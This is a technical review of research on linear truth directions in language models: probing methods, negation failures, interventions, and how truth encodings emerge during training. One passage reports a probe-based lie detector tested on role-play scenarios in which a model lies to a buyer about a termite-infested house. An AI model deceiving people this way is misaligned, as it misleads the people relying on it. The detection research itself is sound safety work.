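The PCA and k-means directions both have a cosine of 0.98 or more with the formality direction. Researchers can avoid this by choosing inputs that vary in little besides the target concept. Tigges and colleagues fitted k-means to the same short review template with different adjectives, so the choice of adjectives supplied much of the information that labels would have provided.

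*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which uses logical consistency instead of labels. The input is a set of yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?", each written once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one of the two versions is true, even if the researcher doesn't know which.

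A linear probe assigns each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all questions:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so on its own it would allow a probe that outputs 0.5 every time. The second term penalises that, but on its own it would allow a probe that assigns both versions a probability of 0. Both terms are zero only when one version gets 1 and the other gets 0. For $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04.

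A probe could also reach zero loss by checking whether the text ends in "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states before training. This removes the constant difference between the two endings, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cautions that it doesn't guarantee the probe finds truth. For example, if each prompt mentions someone's opinion, exactly one version of every pair agrees with that person, so the probe could detect agreement instead of truth.

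The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy, so their evaluation used the test labels to choose the end, even though CCS is trained without labels. CCS averaged 71.2% over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

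PCA on the differences within each pair did almost as well, at 70.1%. The worked example shows why pairing helps. Pairing each true state with the false state of the same formality makes every difference $(2, 0)$ or $(-2, 0)$, so PCA recovers the truth direction exactly.

### Optimising a direction for its effect on the output

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a direction that changes the model's answer in the intended way. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The input is pairs of prompts, together with the output that the model should give if the concept, and nothing else, were copied from one prompt (the source) to the other (the base). For a single direction $\theta$ of length 1, the copying step is directional patching:

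$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{base}} + (\theta \cdot h_{\text{source}} - \theta \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,\theta.$$

Gradient descent adjusts $\theta$ to bring the outputs as close as possible to the intended ones, while the model's weights stay fixed. To find a subspace with more than one dimension, DAS learns a rotation of the whole hidden state and swaps the first few rotated coordinates.

A tiny network from Geiger and colleagues shows why rotation is necessary. The network outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees before storing them in two neurons, so each neuron holds a mixture of the two. Suppose the first input is false and the second is true. Copying the first neuron's value from a run in which both inputs are true should change the answer to "true", but it doesn't because of this mixing. The answer does change if one undoes the rotation before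 the swap.

A larger test used a network trained to recognize when two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched within both pairs or differed within both. With DAS, the swaps had the predicted effect in up to 100% of cases, compared with 60% for the best groups of individual neurons found by brute-force search.

Because DAS optimises the output directly, it might find a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Geiger and colleagues tested this on untrained networks that performed at chance. In small networks, DAS could not produce the intended behaviour. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, DAS partly succeeded by exploiting random structure. A DAS direction is therefore more convincing if it also works on prompts and datasets that weren't used to fit it.

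### Choices that change the result

**Centring and scaling.** Adding the same vector to every hidden state leaves the difference in means unchanged, but it can put every score on the same side of a threshold at zero. Marks and Tegmark avoid this by subtracting each dataset's mean. This method assumes that the new dataset has a similar balance of true and false statements, and it can't be used on a single statement. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the features brought a linear classifier's direction closer to the known one, whereas the difference-in-means direction did not depend on the scaling. A probe fitted on standardised coordinates gives a direction in the model's own coordinates only after its weights are divided by the standard deviations used to standardise them.

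**Token position.** In "Paris is a city in France.", only the hidden states at "France" and the full stop can reflect whether the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark use the hidden state at the full stop. When they used the one at the last word instead, the main directions of variation sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

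Some researchers average the hidden states over all tokens. If each word and the full stop is one token, "Paris is a city in France." has seven tokens, and the first five have the same hidden states as in "Paris is a city in Japan." Averaging over all seven therefore reduces the difference between the two sentences to two-sevenths of the average difference at the last two tokens. It also mixes the difference between the country names with whatever the model has stored at the full stop. Averaging makes more sense when the evidence is spread across a long text.

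**Layer.** Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment directions from simple templates transferred best to real reviews near the middle of the model. But trying every layer and reporting the best test score overstates the probe's accuracy. If a probe's true accuracy is 80% at each of 32 layers and the test set has 200 reviews, chance typically moves each score by about 3 percentage points, and the best of 32 independent scores would average about 86%. The real inflation is smaller because scores from neighbouring layers are not independent. Choosing the layer on one set of held-out examples and reporting accuracy on another avoids this inflation. The same applies to choosing token positions and regularization penalties.

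### More than one direction

A single direction may miss part of a concept. The most direct extension is to use a *subspace* (a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent), which DAS can fit by swapping several coordinates at once. In the original DAS, the researcher has to choose the number of dimensions, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it during training.

Adding dimensions to the subspace does not always help. Tigges and colleagues fitted DAS to template reviews and tested it on real ones from SST. Swapping one dimension reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases, swapping two in 49.0% and swapping three in 39.4%, which suggests that the extra dimensions fitted peculiarities of the templates. A larger subspace can also contain something other than the intended concept. In the language model BERT, Geiger and colleagues found a 256-dimensional subspace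 that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but it split almost perfectly into two parts that stored the identities of the two words.

A *concept cone* is more restrictive than a subspace. It consists of all the directions that one can make by adding non-negative multiples of several perpendicular vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$:

$$\lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0.$$

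The multiples can't be negative because every direction in the cone is supposed to push the model the same way, and $-v_1$ would push it the opposite way.

Wollschläger and colleagues developed cones to study how models refuse requests. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu et al., 2025) applied them to simple factual statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, which Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models had to judge with "Yes" or "No". The training loss had three terms: adding a vector should turn the answer to a false statement into "Yes", ablating it should turn the answer to a true statement into "No", and neither should change the model's responses to unrelated instructions much.

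The next test measured how often ablating a direction made a correct answer wrong, using 64 random directions from each cone. For cones of one to five dimensions, the rate was always 100% in Qwen2.5-7B and at least 97.3% in Gemma-2-9B. It fell further in the smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B it dropped from 100% with two dimensions to 27.1% with five, and in Qwen2.5-3B from 98.6% with one to 45.1% with two, though it recovered to 78.9% with four.

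Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference in means captures only one part of a multi-dimensional truth representation. In Gemma-2-9B, its cosine with the first vector of each cone was between 0.12 and 0.23, and its cosine with every other vector was below 10⁻⁸. These near-zero cosines are weak evidence for the conclusion. Random vectors in a space of this size typically have cosines of around 0.02, so values this close to zero almost certainly come from the fitting procedure rather than the model.

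A more serious problem is that a direction that only makes the model more inclined to say "Yes" could satisfy the first two terms of the loss. The third term would hardly penalise it, because most of the unrelated instructions don't ask for a yes or no. Yu and colleagues got similar results with "true" and "false" as the answers, and with unrestricted output the models sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein", so the effect isn't tied to one pair of tokens. It could still be a general tendency to agree. Asking the models to answer "No" to true statements would help to distinguish that tendency from a representation of truth. The same method did not produce a meaningful cone for sentiment on SST.

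## The truth direction in simple true and false statements

A method that fits a direction to labelled statements will return one even if the model does not represent truth. In 2022 and 2023, researchers disagreed about what the first truth probes had found. Two groups reported probes that could distinguish true statements from false ones, but a third then showed that such probes failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark responded with a study of LLaMA-2, and much of the later research built on it.

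### The first truth probes and the word "not"

Burns and colleagues tested whether contrast-consistent search (CCS) stays accurate when a model's own answers go wrong. They began each prompt with several questions and wrong answers. This had little effect on the accuracy of most models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The CCS probe on UnifiedQA's hidden states scored 83.8% with the wrong answers in the prompt and 82.1% without them. CCS was much less accurate on GPT-J, the only one of the six models that, like most current language models, simply predicts each token from the ones before it. It scored 61.7% on GPT-J, and the lowest possible score is 50%, because the end of the direction counted as "true" is whichever gives the higher accuracy.

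Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 labelled statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" (true) and "Indium is in the Lanthanide group" (false). They trained a small non-linear network to classify the statements from the model's hidden states. They always tested it on a topic missing from its training data, so it could not succeed by learning facts about that topic. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

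Azaria and Mitchell also explain how a model can write a sentence that its hidden states mark as false. The model generates one word at a time, and an early word may leave few accurate ways to finish the sentence. Given "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried both methods on LLaMA 30B. The labelled probes again worked on new topics, with accuracies between 69% and 97%. They then negated statements from two of the topics, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy was 37% to 41% on negated scientific facts, depending on the layer, and 43% to 56% on negated claims about companies. It reached only 53% to 63% even after they added the original versions of the test statements and negated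 statements from the other topic to the training data.

A probe that classified 82% of the original facts correctly but ignored the word "not" would get about 18% of the negated ones right. The actual probes scored between that and chance, so they did not ignore the word entirely, but they were not detecting truth either.

CCS was 50% to 57% accurate on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. The probe had minimised its loss by detecting negation, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the hidden states to prevent this.

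Despite these failures, LLaMA 30B might represent truth elsewhere, since Levinstein and Herrmann probed only layers 52, 56 and 60 of 60. Some of the training statements, which came from Azaria and Mitchell, were also doubtful, such as the claim that humans have five senses.

### Statements that leave little room for doubt

Marks and Tegmark built datasets of statements that their models could almost certainly identify as true or false. Each dataset has one template and one topic, but the datasets differ widely. They include claims about cities and Spanish words, comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), and statements that join two city claims with "and" or "or".

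They also removed some shortcuts. In the false city statements, each country appears about as often as in the true ones, so a probe can't succeed by learning that statements ending in "China" are usually true. In the "and" statements, each of the two claims is independently true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.71), so half of the combined statements are true. As a harder test, Marks and Tegmark added three existing collections of more varied and sometimes ambiguous claims, including CounterFact, which contains statements such as "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish."

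### Where the model keeps the information

Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching to find the hidden states that affect the model's judgement. Their prompt contains one true statement labelled "TRUE" and one false statement labelled "FALSE", then ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran LLaMA-2-13B on the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", saved the hidden states and copied them into the Chicago run one at a time. After each copy, they measured the log-probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE".

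Hidden states in three places had a large effect. Those at the city's name probably represent the city itself. Those at the end of the prompt already contain the answer, since the logit lens ranks tokens such as "true", "True" and "TRUE" highest there. The third group is at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. These tokens are the same in both prompts, so attention must have carried the difference in their hidden states from the city's name.

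Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the hidden states at the end of the statement store its truth value. Patching alone can't establish this, because copying the full stop's hidden state would also change the answer if that state stored only "Toronto" and a later layer compared it with "Canada". The pattern was also less regular in the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, where the full stop mattered for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish translations.

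### Pictures of the hidden states

Marks and Tegmark recorded these states at the full stop, in layer 15 for the 13B model. This time they gave the model each statement on its own, without asking whether it was true. They then plotted the states along their first two principal components, the directions of greatest variation. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements from the same dataset formed visibly separate groups.

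This is partly because the datasets were designed so that little apart from truth varies within each one. The first component of the city statements is more telling, because it also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including the more varied ones.

The direction separating true from false statements differed between some datasets. In the 13B model, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, while in the 70B model they were the same. In the 7B model, these statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". For city statements and their negations in the 13B model, the directions were opposite in earlier layers, at right angles in layer 12, and aligned in later layers.

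Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model also represents a feature such as "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated, so this feature correlates with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in statements like "Beijing is not in China". If an association direction $a$ and a truth direction $t$ are perpendicular and equally strong, true and false statements separate along $t + a$ in the affirmative dataset and along $t - a$ in the negated one, and these two directions are also perpendicular. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, later gave a two-dimensional account of negation.

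### Transfer between unrelated statements

A truth probe should work on statements that differ in topic and form from its training data. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes with logistic regression, difference in means and CCS, and tested them across all their datasets. The probes transferred better in larger models and when the training data included both statements and their opposites.

For city statements, most of this improvement came from better accuracy on negated Spanish translations, as expected from training data that includes "not". But adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones also helped, even though neither set contains "not" or resembles the other datasets. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on these number comparisons exceeded 95% accuracy on Spanish translations with all three methods Marks and Tegmark used.

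### Truth or probability

Such a probe could have found something other than truth that the two kinds of statement share. The most obvious candidate is how probable the text is, since models learn from text in which "Paris is in France" is more common than "Paris is in Japan". Azaria and Mitchell had already noted that a sentence's probability is only a weak signal of truth, because it also depends on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. In Marks and Tegmark's short templates the connection is much closer, as the correlations between truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to each statement show:

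| Dataset | Example | Correlation of truth with log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China." (false) | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | "The city of Baghdad is not in China." (true) | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." (false) | 0.95 |
| Negated Spanish translations | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'." (true) | −0.89 |

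The negative correlations arise because the model's predictions largely follow word associations. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France a higher probability than any other country, even though France makes the statement false. A probe that tracked probability would therefore do well on the affirmative datasets and badly on the negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark tested this with 10,000 passages generated by LLaMA-13B that made no factual claims. Each passage ended with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. Probes trained to tell the two endings apart were accurate on Spanish translations but fell below chance on some other datasets, especially those with a negative correlation.

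This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about truth beyond the plausibility of the text, but the conclusion depends on the negated statements. The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations does not by itself rule out probability as the explanation, because truth and probability almost coincide in the Spanish dataset.

### Making the model treat false statements as true

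To test whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark changed its hidden states while it classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false. The prompt again contained two labelled examples, followed by a new statement and "This statement is:". They added the probe's direction to the hidden states at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones.

They measured the result with the *normalised indirect effect* (NIE). Let $D$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", with $D^+$ its value for true statements, $D^-$ its value for false statements, and $D^-_*$ its value for false statements after the intervention. Then

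$$\text{NIE}_{\text{false}\to\text{true}} = \frac{D^-_* - D^-}{D^+ - D^-}.$$

If $D^+$ is 0.6 and $D^-$ is −0.4, an intervention that raises the value for false statements to 0.45 has an NIE of 0.85. An NIE of 0 means no effect, and an NIE of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does real true ones. The formula for turning true statements into false ones swaps the roles of $D^+$ and $D^-$. Marks and Tegmark obtained these values:

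| Training statements | Method | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
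| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

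A direction derived from statements about cities can thus change the model's answers about Spanish words. This makes it unlikely that the hidden states at the full stop matter only because they encode the name of the city.

In the 13B model, the difference in means had a much larger effect than logistic regression, although the two classified Spanish translations about equally well. When trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference in means had a false-to-true effect of 0.85, compared with 0.33 for logistic regression. In the 70B model the gap was smaller, and logistic regression sometimes had a slightly larger effect.

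Part of the gap may come from the lengths of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it would raise the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. This makes the difference-in-means vector as long as the full distance between the two averages, while the logistic regression vector is only as long as the part of that distance that lies along the probe's direction. If the cosine between the two directions were 0.3, the logistic regression vector would be 30% as long as the difference-in-means vector.

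Two of the results are puzzling. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on Spanish translations, but in the 13B model it reduced the false-to-true effect of the difference in means from 0.71 to 0.26. The difference in means between likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70, even though it is a poor truth probe.

The choice of test statements may explain the second result. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish translations, so a vector that makes a statement seem more probable might also make the model call it true. Marks and Tegmark mention this possibility but still list the result as unexplained. This explanation also doesn't account for why the logistic regression direction from the same text had almost no effect in the 13B model. Repeating the intervention on negated Spanish translations would help test it, because the correlation there is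 −0.89 and a probability direction should push the answers the wrong way.

### True, or commonly believed

Levinstein and Herrmann also raised a conceptual objection, which better data only partly resolves. A probe learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data, and many properties coincide with truth on simple statements, such as being true and commonly believed, or true and easy to verify online. "Paris is in France" has all of these properties.

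CCS doesn't avoid the problem. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$, such as being commonly believed,

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{, or not } P) = 1.$$

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be as consistent as a probe for truth.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Their negated statements show only that the direction doesn't represent the probability of the text. "The city of Baghdad is not in China" is an improbable sentence, yet nearly everyone who considered it would agree with it. Separating truth from common belief requires statements that are true but widely rejected, or false but widely accepted. Such statements are harder to label without controversy, and the model may make the same mistakes as most people.

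Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not reveal what the model "believes". Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can make accurate predictions by reversing the uncle's, but those predictions are not what the uncle thinks. They borrow three conditions from Harding for a pattern in a network to represent a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. Marks and Tegmark address the first condition with probes and the second with interventions. They offer little evidence on the third because they chose statements that the models were unlikely to get wrong.

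### Why training might produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that keeping track of truth helps even a model trained only to predict text, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text claims that the moon landing was a hoax, the next claim is more likely than usual to be that the Earth is flat.

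They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This supports the pattern only indirectly, because the label marks events that did not happen and so also covers an accurate report that a meeting did not take place.

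Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language of four-token sequences, each consisting of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. One can think of "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading can predict the last token better. With a very large number of attributes, its loss on that token falls by

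$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when half of the sequences are true but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

At 99%, a one-layer transformer memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 training batches. It then predicted the correct attribute even in false sequences. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true sequences from false ones. Around the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised answer when the first pair was false.

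A simplified version of the model shows how the separation can arise. When the model reads "France's capital", it adds a vector for the predicted answer, "Paris", and subtracts a vector for "France's capital". If it then reads "Paris", it subtracts the "Paris" vector and adds the one for "France's capital", so all the vectors cancel. If it reads "Rome" instead, it subtracts the "Rome" vector and adds the one for "Italy's capital", so all four vectors remain.

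Suppose all these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The hidden state at the second token contains that token's vector, a vector for its position and half of what remains from the comparison. Its squared length is 2 for a true pair and $2 + 4 \cdot \tfrac14 = 3$ for a false one. Normalisation rescales both hidden states to length 1, so their position component becomes $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ for the true pair and $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ for the false one. A threshold of 0.65 on this component separates true pairs from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear boundary can separate them in this model without normalisation.

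Larger transformers with 2 to 9 layers, trained on pairs of CounterFact sentences, went through the same two phases. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each model on one kind of fact at a time, such as where people work, so this experiment doesn't explain why one truth direction would cover many topics.

In models trained on ordinary text, the evidence fits the general idea better than the particular mechanism. Llama 3 8B gave the correct final word of a statement about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding three times the difference in means at layer 11 tended to raise the correct word's probability, even after false sentences.

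Ravfogel and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through its training, using a probe that had to tell whether the preceding sentences were true:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

Here the probe improved gradually while the model was still learning facts, with no sudden second phase. In Pythia, the separation builds up over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues did not find that normalisation produces it.

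Their account is also relevant to the problem of common belief. In the artificial language, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. A model trained this way would learn to detect when a statement disagrees with most of its training data, which is the same as detecting falsehood only where the data is mostly correct.

### Newer models

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared layers by dividing the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each class. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio was highest at layer 12 (counting from zero), consistent with Marks and Tegmark, who saw the structure emerge in the early-middle layers of LLaMA-2. The paper also found that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models tend to have stronger ones, particularly for statements with negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions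 in LLMs* (2026) builds on linear decoding of truth by testing it in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models on claims that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille."

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, an independent researcher's study of 14 small models, gives the most detailed figures for a single direction. For each pair of sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", he subtracted one hidden state from the other. He then took the main direction of these differences and tested it on pairs that he had not used to find it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the results depended heavily on the facts:

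| Statements | AUROC of the single direction | AUROC of a full linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 CounterFact pairs | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The model completed only 32% of 200 sampled CounterFact prompts correctly, so the lower scores on CounterFact may largely reflect facts that it doesn't know. Vicidomini also argues that truth takes up more dimensions when the model knows less, because the probe's advantage grows from 0.051 on common facts to 0.062 on CounterFact. That difference is so small that it is weak evidence for this, especially with only 45 pairs of common facts. The advantage of 0.203 on the mixed set is harder to dismiss, and suggests that the best direction varies with the kind of statement.

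Vicidomini also measured the effect of removing the final full stop. Without it, the last tokens are "star" and "planet", and the direction partly reflects the words themselves. Across six models, removing the full stop reduced the full probe's average advantage from 0.094 to 0.016, which made truth look almost one-dimensional.

All the pairs in these tests were affirmative. Vicidomini fitted a direction to affirmative statements and applied it to negated ones. The AUROC was 0.079, which means the direction usually ranked false statements above true ones.

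## Negation, depth and task difficulty in truth directions

The direction that Vicidomini fitted to affirmative statements has an AUROC of 0.079 on negated ones. This is further from chance (0.5) than 0.9 is, so the direction separates true negated statements from false ones well, but with the sign reversed. Other probes fitted to affirmative statements score near chance on negated ones, and some transfer well. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a formula in *Truth is Universal* that can account for all three outcomes.

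### Why a probe can invert

Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let the polarity $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The formula approximates the hidden state at the end of a statement as

$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state of statements with the same topic and polarity. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does the same among affirmative statements, but among negated ones it points the opposite way.

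Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a difference-in-means probe lies along $t_G + t_P$. Among negated statements, they differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. Whether the affirmative probe works on negated statements depends on the dot product of the two directions:

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2.$$

The cross terms cancel, so this holds whatever the angle between $t_G$ and $t_P$. On negated statements, the probe inverts if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, falls to chance if they are equally long, and transfers if $t_G$ is longer. For example, if $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$, the probe is $(1, 2)$. A true negated statement lies at $(1, -2)$ relative to the mean of the negated statements and scores −3, while a false one scores 3. If $t_P$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, both score 0. If it is $(0, 0.5)$, the true statement scores 0.75 and the false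 one −0.75.

The product $\tau p$ is the truth value that a statement would have without any "not", so it is 1 for both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China". A model that ignored "not" would have a $t_P$ but no $t_G$. This makes $t_P$ closely related to the "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark suggested.

The model has to multiply the truth of the bare claim by the polarity to get the truth of the whole statement. No weighted sum of the two gives the right answer in all four cases, so a linear probe can't compute this product from them. Some layer of the model must do it, which suggests that $t_P$ should appear earlier in the network than $t_G$.

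### Evidence from one layer

Bürger and colleagues tested the formula on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and inventors, with a negated version of every statement. They took hidden states from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and fitted the two directions by least squares. With balanced data, this gives

$$t_G = \tfrac14(D_A + D_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac14(D_A - D_N),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_N$ are the differences in means for affirmative and negated statements. On topics left out of the fitting, $t_G$ had an AUROC close to 1 for both polarities. For $t_P$ it was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

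They then looked for further truth directions by applying PCA to the average hidden states of each dataset's true and false statements. Two components explained over 60% of the variance in these averages, and their cosines with $t_G$ and $t_P$ were 0.98 and 0.97. Adding German translations and statements with "and" or "or" produced no significant third component. In the raw hidden states, the same two components explain only about 10% of the variance.

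Two dimensions also don't capture all of the structure. After Bürger and colleagues removed the plane of $t_G$ and $t_P$, a probe could still separate true from false city statements, though a direction fitted to cities and their negations no longer generalized to other topics. Number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" varied along $t_G$ but not $t_P$, as if they had no polarity.

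Bürger and colleagues also built a lie detector from $t_G$, with a separate polarity direction that adjusts the threshold for negated statements. They tested it on role-play scenarios, such as one in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct plays an estate agent selling a house with termites. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, the detector was 93.8% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 90.5% for the difference in means. The strong result for the difference in means is expected because, when the training data has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $t_P$ averages out and the difference in means is $2t_G$.

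The detector might respond to the incentive to lie rather than to the lie itself. It correctly classified 82% of the honest replies in scenarios with such an incentive, but there were only six.

### The balance shifts with depth

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi repeated the analysis at every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe fitted to affirmative city statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On their negations, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, then recovered in the middle layers.

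They also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7 the share was about 0.38 for $t_P$ and 0.1 for $t_G$. At layer 12 it was about 0.33 for each, and by layer 16 the share for $t_P$ had declined and $t_G$ explained more. Because $\tau$ and $\tau p$ are always 1 or −1, the variance due to each direction in balanced data is its squared length, provided the directions are roughly perpendicular, so the shares can be used directly in the formula. The share for $t_G$ minus the share for $t_P$ is −0.28 at layer 7, where the probe inverts, and about zero at layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had found that the affirmative direction doesn't separate negated statements well. The agreement in sign is reassuring because the formula describes differences in means, while Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence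 of opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions in LLaMA-2-13B.

Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing mainly sentence polarity. That can't be quite right, because every statement in an affirmative dataset has the same polarity, so polarity can't separate true statements from false ones. It is more accurate to say that early layers represent whether the claim without "not" is true, and that the effect of "not" comes later. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) fits this timing, since it locates the attention heads that causally affect negation in the middle layers.

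Poulis and colleagues conclude from these results that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. This seems right if the subspace is taken to be a plane with two equally important directions. But the results still fit the formula, because both the inversion and the recovery follow from it if the lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ can change between layers. Bürger and colleagues also claimed only that the truth subspace has *at least* two dimensions.

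The evidence for universality is that similar planes were found in six models, each at about the layer where true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. This criterion may tend to select layers in the transition, because the squared distance between true and false, averaged over affirmative and negated statements, is proportional to $\|t_G\|^2 + \|t_P\|^2$, which is large when both directions are present.

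The choice of layer complicates comparisons between models too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics, tested them on the negations and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The paper attributes this to the greater capability of the larger models. Capability may well be part of the explanation, but the paper probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where the formula predicts scores near 0.5 that could fall on either side of the threshold. Probes at a later layer might have succeeded on more topics.

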